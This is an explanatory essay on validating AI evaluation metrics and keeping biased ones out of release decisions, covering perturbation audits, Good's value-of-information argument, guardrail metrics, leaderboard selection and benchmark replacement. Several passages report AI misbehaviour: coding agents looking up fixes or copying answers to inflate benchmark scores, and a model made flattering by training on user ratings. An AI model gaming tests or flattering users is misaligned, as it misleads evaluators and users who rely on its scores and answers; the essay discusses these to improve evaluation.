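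They tested eight automatic metrics against human judgements on four datasets, and added a fifth, HAGRID, as an independent check. The results below are for three of the metrics: an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another; BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are; and MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. Each number is the probability that the metric scores a supported sentence higher than an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

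| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.904 | 0.692 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.565 | 0.569 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight metrics on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but little better than guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore was the best on LFQA and one of the weakest on AttributedQA. Long answers alone don't explain the reversal, because HAGRID also has long answers and the entailment model was the best metric there. Ding and colleagues suspect that long source passages contribute, but could not isolate the cause.

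Choosing the metric with the best average record did not help. The researchers held out each of the four main datasets in turn and chose the metric that did best on the other three. This led them to choose the entailment model for LFQA, and MiniCheck only for Stanford-GenSearch and ExpertQA. Over all four datasets, the chosen metric fell short of the best available one by an average of 0.172, compared with 0.044 if they had used MiniCheck throughout.

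An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was more stable, with results between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets. It was not the best metric on all of them, cost about 100 times as much, and returned no valid score for 15% of the items. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items independently. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47), so their agreement was not good evidence that the labels were right.

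Ding and colleagues recommend having people label a representative sample of the target dataset and comparing the candidate metrics on it. Their study shows that a metric can fail to distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones, but they did not test whether such a metric would also rank AI systems wrongly. It would still rank them correctly if its bias were the same for every system.

### Perturbation audits

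An easier way to look for validity problems is a perturbation audit, in which evaluators edit the questions and check how the score changes. The score should stay the same after surface edits that preserve the meaning, such as capitalising or paraphrasing a question, but it should change after edits to the substance. For example, a model should help a user who asks how to kill a process on a computer, even if the question is in capitals, but it should refuse if the evaluator replaces the process with a neighbour.

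Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, summarise the result as a ratio:

ratio = average change after edits to the substance / average change after surface edits

The ratio divides the change in results from edits to the substance by the change from surface edits. The surface change is the larger of the changes from formatting and paraphrasing, with a minimum of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. On XSTest, a benchmark of excessive refusal, edits to the substance changed the results of the model Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.817 on average and surface edits by 0.140, for a ratio of 5.8. The ratio ignores the direction of the change, so a model that moved the wrong way, refusing harmless requests and granting harmful ones, could also get a high value.

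### How an audit's code can manufacture its conclusion

Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and found that several of their striking results came from their own software. They sorted the problems into five types, none of which a reader could have detected from the published numbers:

- Some edits never reached the model. The scoring program built its own version of each question and ignored an edit to the answer labels. On BBQ and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, every "edited" question was identical to the original. An audit with this fault makes a benchmark look more stable than it is.

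- A program that searched for answers in the model's text could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that merely changed how the model phrased its answers could therefore change the score.

- Some scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. Mistral appeared to be 99% fair on CrowS-Pairs, which contrasts more and less stereotypical sentences, because the program counted the stereotypical sentence as correct. On one version of TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and Qwen scored 100%.

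- The error bars treated original and edited questions as unrelated, although each edited question belongs to a particular original. In an early run with a third model, this produced an interval 26.4 wide around a ratio of about 9.5. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, since they did not rerun that case with the correct method.

- The ratio did not suit every benchmark. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when an edit changes a person's group. Qwen's answers did not change at all, so its ratio was zero. That could mean that the benchmark is broken or that the model is perfectly fair, and the ratio can't distinguish the two.

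Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while fixing the ignored edits. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful text, the new program looked for the answer among the model's 50 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). For most items, neither possible answer was among them, so the program used a default. Surface edits then had exactly zero effect, which looked like perfect stability. They noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

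### The six-point gate

To keep such errors out of published conclusions, Li and colleagues propose that an audit result should count as confirmatory only if it passes six checks:

1. Fewer than 20% of the edits leave the scored question unchanged, and any program that extracts answers can read at least 95% of them.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing, by at least two standard errors.
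3. Surface edits change the results by at least 0.02, so that the ratio does not divide by almost nothing.
4. The error bars keep each edited question paired with its original.
5. The audit states whether the benchmark's score is supposed to move or hold when the substance changes.
6. After every repair to the scoring code, the team inspects the scores and adds a test that fails on the old error.

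A benchmark that surface edits really did not affect would fail the third check, even though an ideal benchmark would behave this way. The check is still a sensible warning, because a change of zero was also a symptom of ignored edits and of the ToxiGen error.

The two models and five benchmarks made ten pairs, with these results:

| Result | Pairs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 3: both models on CrowS-Pairs, Mistral on BBQ | The edits did not reach the scored text, or the ratio did not suit the benchmark |
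| Unvalidated scorer | 3: both models on ToxiGen, Qwen on XSTest | Nobody had checked the scoring program against human labels |
| Failed numerical checks | 2: Qwen on BBQ, Mistral on XSTest | The original score was too close to guessing; Mistral on XSTest also failed the third check |
| Exploratory | 2: both models on TruthfulQA | Passed the checks in force, but the last two were not yet in force |
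| Confirmatory | 0 | |

No pair could have been confirmatory, because Li and colleagues had proposed the fifth and sixth checks but not fully implemented them. The absence of confirmatory pairs is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether any benchmark is valid. The case study is also small, covering two models, 200 questions per benchmark and one team's code. It shows that these errors happen in practice but not how common they are in other audits.

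The failed checks prevented at least one misleading headline claim, that Mistral's ratio of about 85 on XSTest was outstanding evidence of validity. The ratio was high mainly because its denominator was tiny, since surface edits had changed Mistral's results by at most 0.012.

### When to stop auditing

An evaluator can check an audit of a benchmark, without needing a further audit, by testing it on cases where the correct result is known in advance. For example, the evaluator can reverse the answer key, submit a program that always picks the first option, or make an edit that changes nothing of substance, and see whether the audit gives the expected result. Passing such a test shows only that the audit catches that type of error, so the evaluator should plant the errors that would most damage the decision.

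Evaluators also often treat human judgement as the final check, but people make mistakes too. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that human labels are useful insofar as they apply an explicit criterion in a way that others can audit. If the criterion for sycophancy is that a model praises a plan more when the user claims to have written it, outsiders can check the labelled cases against that rule and dispute them. They have much less to check if they are told only that experts found the answers acceptable.

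As with pairs of AI auditors, another layer of review helps only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the layer below.

How precisely a metric's errors must be measured depends on the decision. Suppose a developer allows at most 5% of answers to be harmful, and tests with planted examples suggest that its AI judge misses no more than half of harmful answers. If the judge flags 1% of answers, the true rate is at most about 2%, before allowing for sampling error, and a more precise audit would not change the decision. If it flags 3%, the true rate could be as high as 6%, so the developer needs to know more about what the judge misses.

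A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop checking as soon as the result is favourable. It can guard against this by choosing the stopping rule before it sees the score. Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish every error they found, how they found it, whether a repair had introduced it, and how much fixing it changed the result.

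## When should a biased metric be watched but not allowed to decide?

After an audit, developers often find that a metric is biased but still informative. Banning it from release decisions would discard whatever information it provides about the model. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, ignoring free information never helps on average.

### The value of free information

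The mathematician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched the same idea in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson came close to it in 1931, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

Someone who sees a test's result before deciding can choose the best action for that result, instead of one action to cover every possible result. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, the value of looking first (the average of the maxima) is never less than the value of deciding now (the maximum of an average).

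Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is safe. Releasing a safe model is worth 10 units, releasing an unsafe one is worth −20, and delaying is worth 0. Without further evidence, release has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the developer delays. Now suppose the developer also has a safety test that is strongly biased towards release, which passes 95% of safe models but also 60% of unsafe ones.

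| Result | Chance of this result | Chance that the model is safe | Expected value of release | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 81% | 70% | +1.1 | Release |
| Fail | 19% | 16% | −15.3 | Delay |

Looking at the test result before deciding is worth 0.81 × 1.1, or about 0.9 units, while deciding now is worth 0. The test is badly biased, but it improves the decision because the developer knows its error rates.

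*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) summarises a 1951 result by David Blackwell as showing that extra information never harms someone who maximises expected value, and is useless only if it is pure noise. By this standard, a known constant bias does not make a metric less useful. A score that is always 10 points too low contains the same information as a correct one, because anyone can add the 10 points back.

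Release reviews often violate the assumptions behind Good's and Blackwell's results. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms identifies two assumptions that Good's proof needs. First, examining something must not change it, the way lighting a match to check that it is dry uses up the match. Second, decision-makers must be certain that they will interpret the result correctly and then choose the best action. Blackwell's result requires precise knowledge of how the evidence arises.

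Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false. Wheeler describes the usual reply in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, which is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. These costs are fairly easy to find in a release review.

### When the size of the bias is unknown

In the example, the developer gains from releasing after a pass only if fewer than about 71% of unsafe models pass the test. If 90% of unsafe models of this kind actually pass, releasing after a pass has an expected value of −1.5 units, and the developer would have done better not to look at the result.

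Good's argument can still hold when the size of the bias is uncertain. A developer who thinks the pass rate for unsafe models is equally likely to be 50% or 90% can use the average, 70%, and still expect a tiny gain. But the developer needs a sound basis for those probabilities, and experience with earlier models may not provide one, since error rates can differ from model to model, as Fiedler found.

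Eichberger and Pasichnichenko show that when people know only partly how a signal arises, its value can be negative, depending on their attitude to ambiguity. They cite a 2023 experiment in which most ambiguity-averse subjects put a negative value on information. This supports a ban on looking at the metric less than it seems to, because a cautious developer who judged each option by its worst case could see a pass, remember that the rate might be 90%, and delay anyway. Ignorance about the bias is a good reason not to clear a model based on the metric, but it isn't a good reason to stop people from looking at it.

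### Launch pressure

The theorem assumes that people will act on bad news. A team with a launch date may accept a good score and look for flaws in the test only when the score is bad. Because the metric is biased, the team will usually find some.

The losses from this can exceed the test's benefit. In the example, if the team explains away about 31% of failing results and releases those models, the losses cancel the test's gain of 0.9 units. Above that rate, the team would do better without the test, assuming it would have delayed release if it had no test.

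Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, advises teams to define what counts as a deterioration before they run an experiment, because otherwise they will explain every one away. This advice comes from a company blog that also advertises Spotify's experimentation software, and it rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison. The advice fits OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to trust user ratings over its expert testers.

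If a metric can't be used to justify a release, developers are no longer rewarded for accepting its good scores uncritically. They can still dismiss its bad scores, so they also need to decide in advance what to do when the metric looks bad.

### Metrics that become targets

A metric can also lose information because it decides. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model how this happens. In their model, what a decision-maker observes is:

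score = true quality + weight × gaming ability

The weight is how strongly the decision depends on the score. If the weight is zero, nobody has a reason to inflate the score, and the score equals true quality. Inflation rises with the weight, and the amount varies because some people are better at gaming the score than others.

Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The model then gives these average squared errors when the decision-maker uses the score to estimate quality:

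| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (score excluded) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (score taken at face value) | 1.00 |

In this case, trusting the score fully is no better than excluding it, and discounting it is much better than either. The discount is hard to maintain because a weight of 0.59 reduces gaming, and a weight of 0.74 then appears more accurate. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to fit new data eventually settles at 0.68, where the errors are larger than at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend committing in advance to a lower weight than the data seem to justify.

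Their model is deliberately simple and assumes that the people who game the score are separate from the person who makes the decision. An AI developer may do both, since it trains the AI system and approves the release. Release reviewers also seldom use explicit weights, so nobody could check whether they had kept to a weight of 0.59. A rule that a metric may not justify a release is cruder than a discount, but violations are much easier to spot.

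### What monitoring still provides

Monitoring a metric can reveal sudden changes that need investigating, including ones that look like good news. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Ron Kohavi and his co-authors, describes Microsoft's test of a new layout for ad titles on its search engine Bing. A few hours after the test began, an alert went off because revenue was too high. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice, but this 12% increase was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States. Similarly, if a model gains 20 points on a coding benchmark between versions, the cause might be progress, leaked answers or a broken grader. The jump is a good reason to find out which, even if nobody trusts the score.

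If a metric's bias has stayed roughly constant across models, monitoring it can also show that a new model is worse than the last one, though not whether either is good enough.

Disagreement between metrics is also useful. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang et al., 2020) gives the example of two metrics that normally move together but move in opposite directions in an experiment. At the large technology companies it describes, this calls for a detailed analysis by data scientists. The disagreement does not show which metric is wrong, or whether the product has improved in one respect and worsened in another. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI similarly concluded that it should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing.

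### The one-way rule

Under the one-way rule, staff must investigate a bad score on a monitored metric, which can delay the release, and the decision then depends on what they find. A good score does not count in favour of release, so the case for release has to come from other evidence.

When a metric is biased towards release, the rule keeps the failing results, which are more informative than the passing ones. In the safety test above, an unsafe model is eight times as likely to fail as a safe one (40% against 5%), while a safe model is only 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (95% against 60%).

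Suppose other evidence indicates a 70% chance that the model is safe. Releasing it without the test is then worth 1 unit, and delaying whenever it fails the test raises the value to about 3 units. Counting a pass in favour of release would add nothing, because the developer would release the model anyway. If the developer has misjudged the test and 90% of unsafe models pass, the value falls to 1.25 units, which is still more than releasing without the test. The rule can lose value when the other evidence is weaker. At a 60% chance of safety, a developer that knows the error rates could gain 0.9 units by releasing after a pass, but the rule doesn't let a pass count in favour of release.

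Airbnb uses alarms in a similar way. When an experiment fails an automatic check, the affected teams review it before launch. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that the system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that reviewers stopped about five of them. Reviewers may have accepted real losses in some of the others in return for larger gains, so those were not necessarily false alarms.

One of Airbnb's checks guards against experiments too small to reveal harm. It requires the standard error to be less than a set fraction, such as 0.8, of the harm that would trigger a review. If a 0.5% fall triggers a review, the standard error must be below 0.4%. AI developers could use the same check in small A/B tests for rare harmful answers.

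### When alarms stop being useful

The one-way rule works badly for a metric that makes almost every model look unsafe. Suppose 95% of unsafe models fail a test, but so do 80% of safe ones. If a model had a 70% chance of being safe before the test, failing lowers that only to 66%, while passing would raise it to 90%. The rule therefore counts failures, which are nearly uninformative, and ignores the more informative passes. Staff also soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Rydberg makes the same point about Spotify, saying that an alarm that goes off in every experiment is too sensitive.

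If a pass is enough to clear a model, the developer has a reason to train models to pass. It is safer to have the alarm triggered by a change in the metric since the previous model, if the bias seems stable. Finding and removing the cause of the false alarms is better still.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments at Microsoft in which metrics were misleading. In one, links on the MSN homepage opened in a new browser tab, and the homepage's measured average loading time rose by 8.32% even though the page had not become slower. Users no longer needed the back button to return to the homepage, so the average no longer included the fast reloads that the button produces. Comparing only the other page loads gave a fair result. In another experiment, Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the page, and the share of the block's displays that led to a click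 fell by 40%. Clicks on the block had risen by 74%, but the number of times users saw it had risen by 200%.

Watching many metrics also produces false alarms by chance. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment, and mark a secondary metric as interesting only if the probability of getting its result by chance is very low, for example below 1 in 1,000. An AI developer should be careful about copying that threshold for a dangerous behaviour, because a stricter threshold also misses more real harm.

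### Goal, guardrail and diagnostic metrics

Companies that run many online experiments usually assign each metric a role before they see its results. Dmitriev and colleagues describe four roles at Microsoft, where most teams compute hundreds of metrics but use only a handful to decide whether to ship a change.

| Role | Example | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Ratio of users in the two groups | An unexpected ratio usually invalidates the experiment |
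| Goal | Visits per user | Shows whether the change succeeded |
| Guardrail | Page loading time | A large deterioration generally rules out the change |
| Diagnostic | Clicks on one part of a page | Helps explain why a goal metric moved |

Microsoft calls its goal metrics the overall evaluation criterion and prefers a single metric, which may combine several measures. A monitor-only metric is much like a diagnostic metric that also triggers alerts. Unlike either of these, a guardrail can count directly against a launch.

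Bing had to stop basing decisions on two metrics that its executives cared about, searches per user and revenue per user. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a bug that gave users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the ads looked relevant by comparison.

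To find a better goal metric, they broke down the monthly number of searches:

searches = users × visits per user × searches per visit

Kohavi and colleagues advised against judging search experiments by the number of searches alone, or by revenue without other constraints. Total searches depend on the number of users, visits per user and searches per visit. The experiment's design fixes the number of users, and searches per visit should fall if people find answers sooner, provided they don't simply give up. Visits per user should rise if people are satisfied, so it became a key part of Bing's goal metric. However, more visits don't prove benefit for every product, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

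Rydberg reports that Spotify requires guardrails in every experiment and rolls back 42% of experiments after guardrails detect a deterioration. But elsewhere in the article, the 42% also includes changes that failed to improve their target, so it does not show how much harm the guardrails prevent.

AI developers can copy these roles more easily than the conditions that make them work. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running over 20,000 experiments a year by 2020, so they could learn which alarms to trust. They could also repeat a surprising experiment with tens of millions of users. A developer that releases a few major models a year has far fewer chances to learn this, and cannot safely check an alarm about dangerous capabilities by releasing the model.

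### OpenAI's tracked evaluations

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and track an important risk only with metrics that aren't allowed to decide a release. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI mostly just tracked hallucination and deception evaluations. It was still extending them, and there were sensible reasons not to let an immature test block a launch over a small difference.

Little else covered the gap. The blocking evaluations were mostly about misuse, so a model could have become more deceptive without failing any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and less formal than the one for safety risks it already tracked.

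OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch goes further than the one-way rule, under which a bad signal can only start an investigation. The promise did not include thresholds, so it left open how bad a signal would have to be to stop a launch.

An immature metric can still reasonably block a launch when the change it shows is too large to be explained by the metric's flaws. Suppose a hallucination test has an error of up to 5 points in either direction for each model. Two equally good models could then score 10 points apart, so a rise of 3 points should not block a launch. A rise of 20 points is far more than the test's flaws could explain, and a developer could reasonably treat a rise that large as blocking until a better test is available.

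### Choosing a role

A developer can choose between correcting, discounting, monitoring and retiring a metric by working through these steps before anyone sees the new model's score:

1. **Check whether the bias matters.** Write down the decision, the construct and the largest plausible error. If an error of that size could not change the decision, use the metric and report its bias.

2. **Correct** the score if staff can measure the bias on the new model itself, for example with fresh human labels that an AI judge has not influenced. The corrected score can then decide, within its margin of error.

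3. **Discount** the score if staff can't measure the bias but have good evidence of its limits. If a refusal test may be up to 4 points too generous and the developer requires 90%, the model must score at least 94%. Those limits may no longer hold if the developer has trained the model on the test or on something similar.

4. **Monitor only** if nobody can set a credible limit on the bias, but a bad score or a sudden change would still be informative. User approval belongs here when an update may have made a model more flattering. The developer should set the alarm level and name the person who must respond. It also needs other evidence that can stop the release for the same risk, and until it has that, it should let very bad scores on the monitored metric block.

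5. **Retire** the metric if neither its value nor its changes help to separate better models from worse ones, or if investigating its alarms costs more than they reveal. A benchmark on which every candidate scores about 99% can still catch a collapse in performance, but if other tests would catch it too, there is little reason to keep running this one.

The order favours keeping information where the developer knows enough to use it, which is the part of Good's argument that still holds. If a developer finds a way to measure a monitored metric's bias on each new model, it can correct the metric and use it in decisions again. It should make that change between releases, when no pending launch depends on it.

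## How do excluded metrics return to decisions, and what stops them?

A developer that stops citing user ratings in its release reviews may still train its models on them. The ratings then still affect the release, because they have shaped the model that the reviewers assess. This is re-entry, the return of an excluded metric to a decision by another route. It can happen without bad faith, because the people who exclude a metric may not know everything that depends on it.

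### Training and selection

Excluded metrics return most directly through training, as OpenAI's April 2025 update shows. The company had used thumbs-up ratings as a training reward, so the model would have had the ratings' bias even if the company had ignored its A/B test.

Choosing between versions has a similar effect. Near the end of training, a developer usually has several variants of about the same quality. If staff pick the one that does best on a metric, the reviewers receive a model selected for that metric, even if nobody mentions the metric in the review.

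*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documents this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public votes. It reports that Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, and that Google tested 10. A company could test many variants at once and publish only the best score.

Selecting the best score biases it upwards, even if all the variants are equally good. Each score contains some luck, and the highest one probably had more good luck than the rest. If 27 identical variants each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

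The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is disputed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing more variants raised the best score, but their paper is inconsistent about the amount. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the reply from the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. That objection is sound, because the gain is proportional to the spread. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

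Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, also ran a small experiment on LMArena itself. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within normal noise, but a company can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

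Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for bias in how people vote. LMArena argues that any non-trivial boost must come from a substantial improvement in the model, but this assumes that voters don't also reward other traits, such as agreeableness.

Private variants can also supply training data, because each one collects prompts from the site's users. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks of interest improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain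 on Chatbot Arena itself.

The two sides also proposed different remedies. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, for example at three. LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, so a company could test 10 variants without getting the label. Publishing every score would at least show readers how many attempts lay behind the best one.

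### Combined indexes

A combined index can hide an excluded metric in its average. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three coding tests. At its launch in May 2026, the index included the company's own version of SWE-bench Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced that test with DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, because some models had copied answers.

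The Decoder reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points. This put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-bench Pro component. If the three tests had equal weight, as they do in the current version, the effect of the change is easy to calculate:

| Tests in the index | Calculation | Score of Codex with GPT-5.5 |
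|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro and two others | Reported | 65 |
| The two others alone | (3 × 65 − 31) / 2 | 82 |
| DeepSWE and the two others | Reported | 76 |

The old test had lowered the average by 17 points, and the replacement lowered it by 6. These figures imply a DeepSWE score of about 64, which matches the lowest score The Decoder gives for Codex on the other tests.

A company that required at least 70 points before buying or approving a coding agent would have rejected Codex in May and accepted it in June, even though neither the agent nor the model had changed. Someone who saw only the overall score would not have known why. Artificial Analysis publishes the score on each test next to the index, which at least lets readers find the cause.

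Averaging also makes a large error look smaller. An error of 30 points on one of three equally weighted tests moves the index by 10 points, which is still larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

### The removal test

The calculation above is an example of a removal test, which checks whether a decision depends on a metric. Reviewers write down the decision and the rule that produces it, remove the metric and everything calculated from it, and apply the same rule to what is left. If the outcome changes, the metric was decisive, whatever its official role.

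The test shows whether a verdict depends on a metric, but it can't show which score is most accurate. In the example, the verdict on Codex depended on SWE-bench Pro, but the test doesn't establish whether 65, 76 or 82 best describes Codex's ability. Dropping the old benchmark and replacing it also give results 6 points apart, so a developer should choose the replacement before it sees the new scores. Otherwise it can pick the option that favours its model.

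Removing one metric at a time can give false reassurance. Chatbot Arena and ArenaHard rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, according to Singh and colleagues. If a model does well on both, removing either one may change nothing because the model still scores well on the other, so a reviewer should also remove them together.

An informal decision has no rule to rerun, but a developer could give a second group of reviewers the same evidence without the metric and compare their verdict with the first group's. Two groups may disagree for other reasons, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison over several releases to judge whether the metric influenced the decisions.

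A biased metric is even harder to exclude if it was used as a training reward, because deleting its score from the review does not remove its effect on the model. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train a second model without the reward. Doing this with a small model would take less compute, but the result might not apply to the large one.

### Thresholds and judges based on the metric

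A developer can retire a test and still use a threshold derived from it. Suppose the grader in its old test of hazardous skills rejected 15% of correct answers, and the developer required extra safeguards at a score of 60%. The developer then adopts an accurate test and sets the new threshold at the score reached by models that got 60% on the old one. Those models actually solve about 71% of the tasks (60 / 0.85), so the new threshold is about 11 points too high. Because of the old test's bias, models that solve between 60% and 71% of the tasks still don't get the extra safeguards, even though the new test is accurate.

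A developer can also reintroduce the bias in user votes by adjusting an AI judge until its rankings match those votes. A high correlation with the excluded metric, like ArenaHard's with Chatbot Arena, is a reason to check for this but not proof of it, since two good tests should also agree.

A metric with a known flaw can also enter a decision as the basis for a new threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. OpenAI favours basing these limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

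The second flaw is the dangerous one because it can make a model that exceeds the limit appear to be under it. This can happen when two models have equal perplexity but one reasons much better, since the measure understates the difference between them. The other evaluations would then have to catch the stronger model, so their thresholds must not be derived from perplexity.

### Rivals' scores and successor tests

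When one company drops a benchmark, others can keep publishing scores on it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but in June *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) still listed scores of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 87.6% for Opus 4.7 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It credited the Opus 4.8 score to another website, so the listing shows that the score was still circulating, not that Anthropic used it in a release decision.

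The score was also hard to interpret. A score of 88.6% means the model solved 443 of 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found flaws in 82 tasks, leaving 418 others, so at least 25 of the solved tasks were flawed. Opus 4.8 led its predecessor by only five tasks. Flawed tasks could easily account for that lead, but it still looks like progress in a table. A competitor that has dropped the benchmark may feel pressure to respond.

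SWE-bench Pro's scores also circulated widely before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. The Center for AI Safety's report *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* cites the 57.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and the 53.4% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were already in use by April. After the withdrawal, Scale AI published scores on its repaired version of the benchmark, which is not the same as continuing to use the original.

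A replacement benchmark can have the same faults as its predecessor if people build it the same way. CAIS moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro because leading models were approaching the limit of the older test. Both benchmarks take their tasks from public software projects that already contain the answer. CAIS found that in some test setups, a model could use ordinary commands to look up the fix in the project's later history or download the corrected code. CAIS gave the models a copy of the project without the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that the official copies might still have the fault and that more capable models might find other ways to get the answers.

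DeepSWE gives agents less opportunity to copy solutions. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote its 113 problems and tests specifically for the benchmark, so no published fixes existed. But in October Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE in its index with FrontierCode, whose tasks again involve changing real open-source projects. In the version Artificial Analysis adopted in November, the tasks are private but the agents have internet access. As a safeguard, an attempt scores zero if a rule-based scanner, or in less clear cases an AI judge, finds that the agent looked up the original solution, so the index now depends partly on that judge's accuracy.

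Before replacing a benchmark, a developer should list its faults and check the new one for each. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination before recommending it, but found its faulty tests only afterwards.

### A register and a map of dependencies

Most of these routes stay open because a ban on a metric is too vague. "Do not rely on user approval" does not tell an engineer whether to use it to choose between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. A register of permitted uses answers such questions in advance. An entry might look like this:

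| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Metric and version | Thumbs-up rate in the chat product, version 4 |
| Known bias | Rises when the model flatters users |
| Role | Monitor only |
| Permitted uses | Raise an alarm if the rate falls by 3 points |
| Forbidden uses | Training reward, choice of checkpoint, argument for release |
| Feeds into | Weekly quality index, calibration of the helpfulness judge |
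| Owner | Head of evaluation, who does not report to the product team |
| Permission expires | With the next major model, or after six months |

The version matters because a metric can change under the same name. Artificial Analysis has switched the AI judge for one component of its index from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Luna and reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria. A permission based on an audit of the old judge should not automatically cover the new one.

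The "feeds into" field starts a dependency map. Staff list every reward, index, threshold, judge and selection step that uses the metric, then everything that uses those, and continue until they reach the release decision. In the example, they would find that the thumbs-up rate helps calibrate the helpfulness judge. If that judge also supplies a training reward, the forbidden metric still affects training. Staff must then recalibrate the judge on other data or place it under the same restrictions.

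A map of a metric's uses includes only those that people record, so it would not show that an engineer chose a checkpoint after glancing at a dashboard. Automatic logs of who opened which scores, and when, would help uncover such cases, as would checking whether decisions correlate unexpectedly strongly with the excluded metric.

### Decision rules and exceptions

A metric left out of every reward and index can still return through informal argument. For example, a reviewer faced with disappointing results may point out that users love the new model. A rule written before the results arrive makes this harder, because it names the metrics that count, their thresholds and what happens when the metrics conflict. Anyone who wants to cite another metric then has to change the rule openly. The rule needs a date and a record of changes, since a team could otherwise write it after seeing the scores.

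The developer can also withhold the excluded metric from the people who decide. A separate team monitors it and alerts them when the value is bad, but never reports a good value. This suits the one-way rule but works less well for public metrics, since reviewers may already have seen the score on a leaderboard or in a competitor's announcement. The need to hide the metric depends on how well people can disregard a number they have seen.

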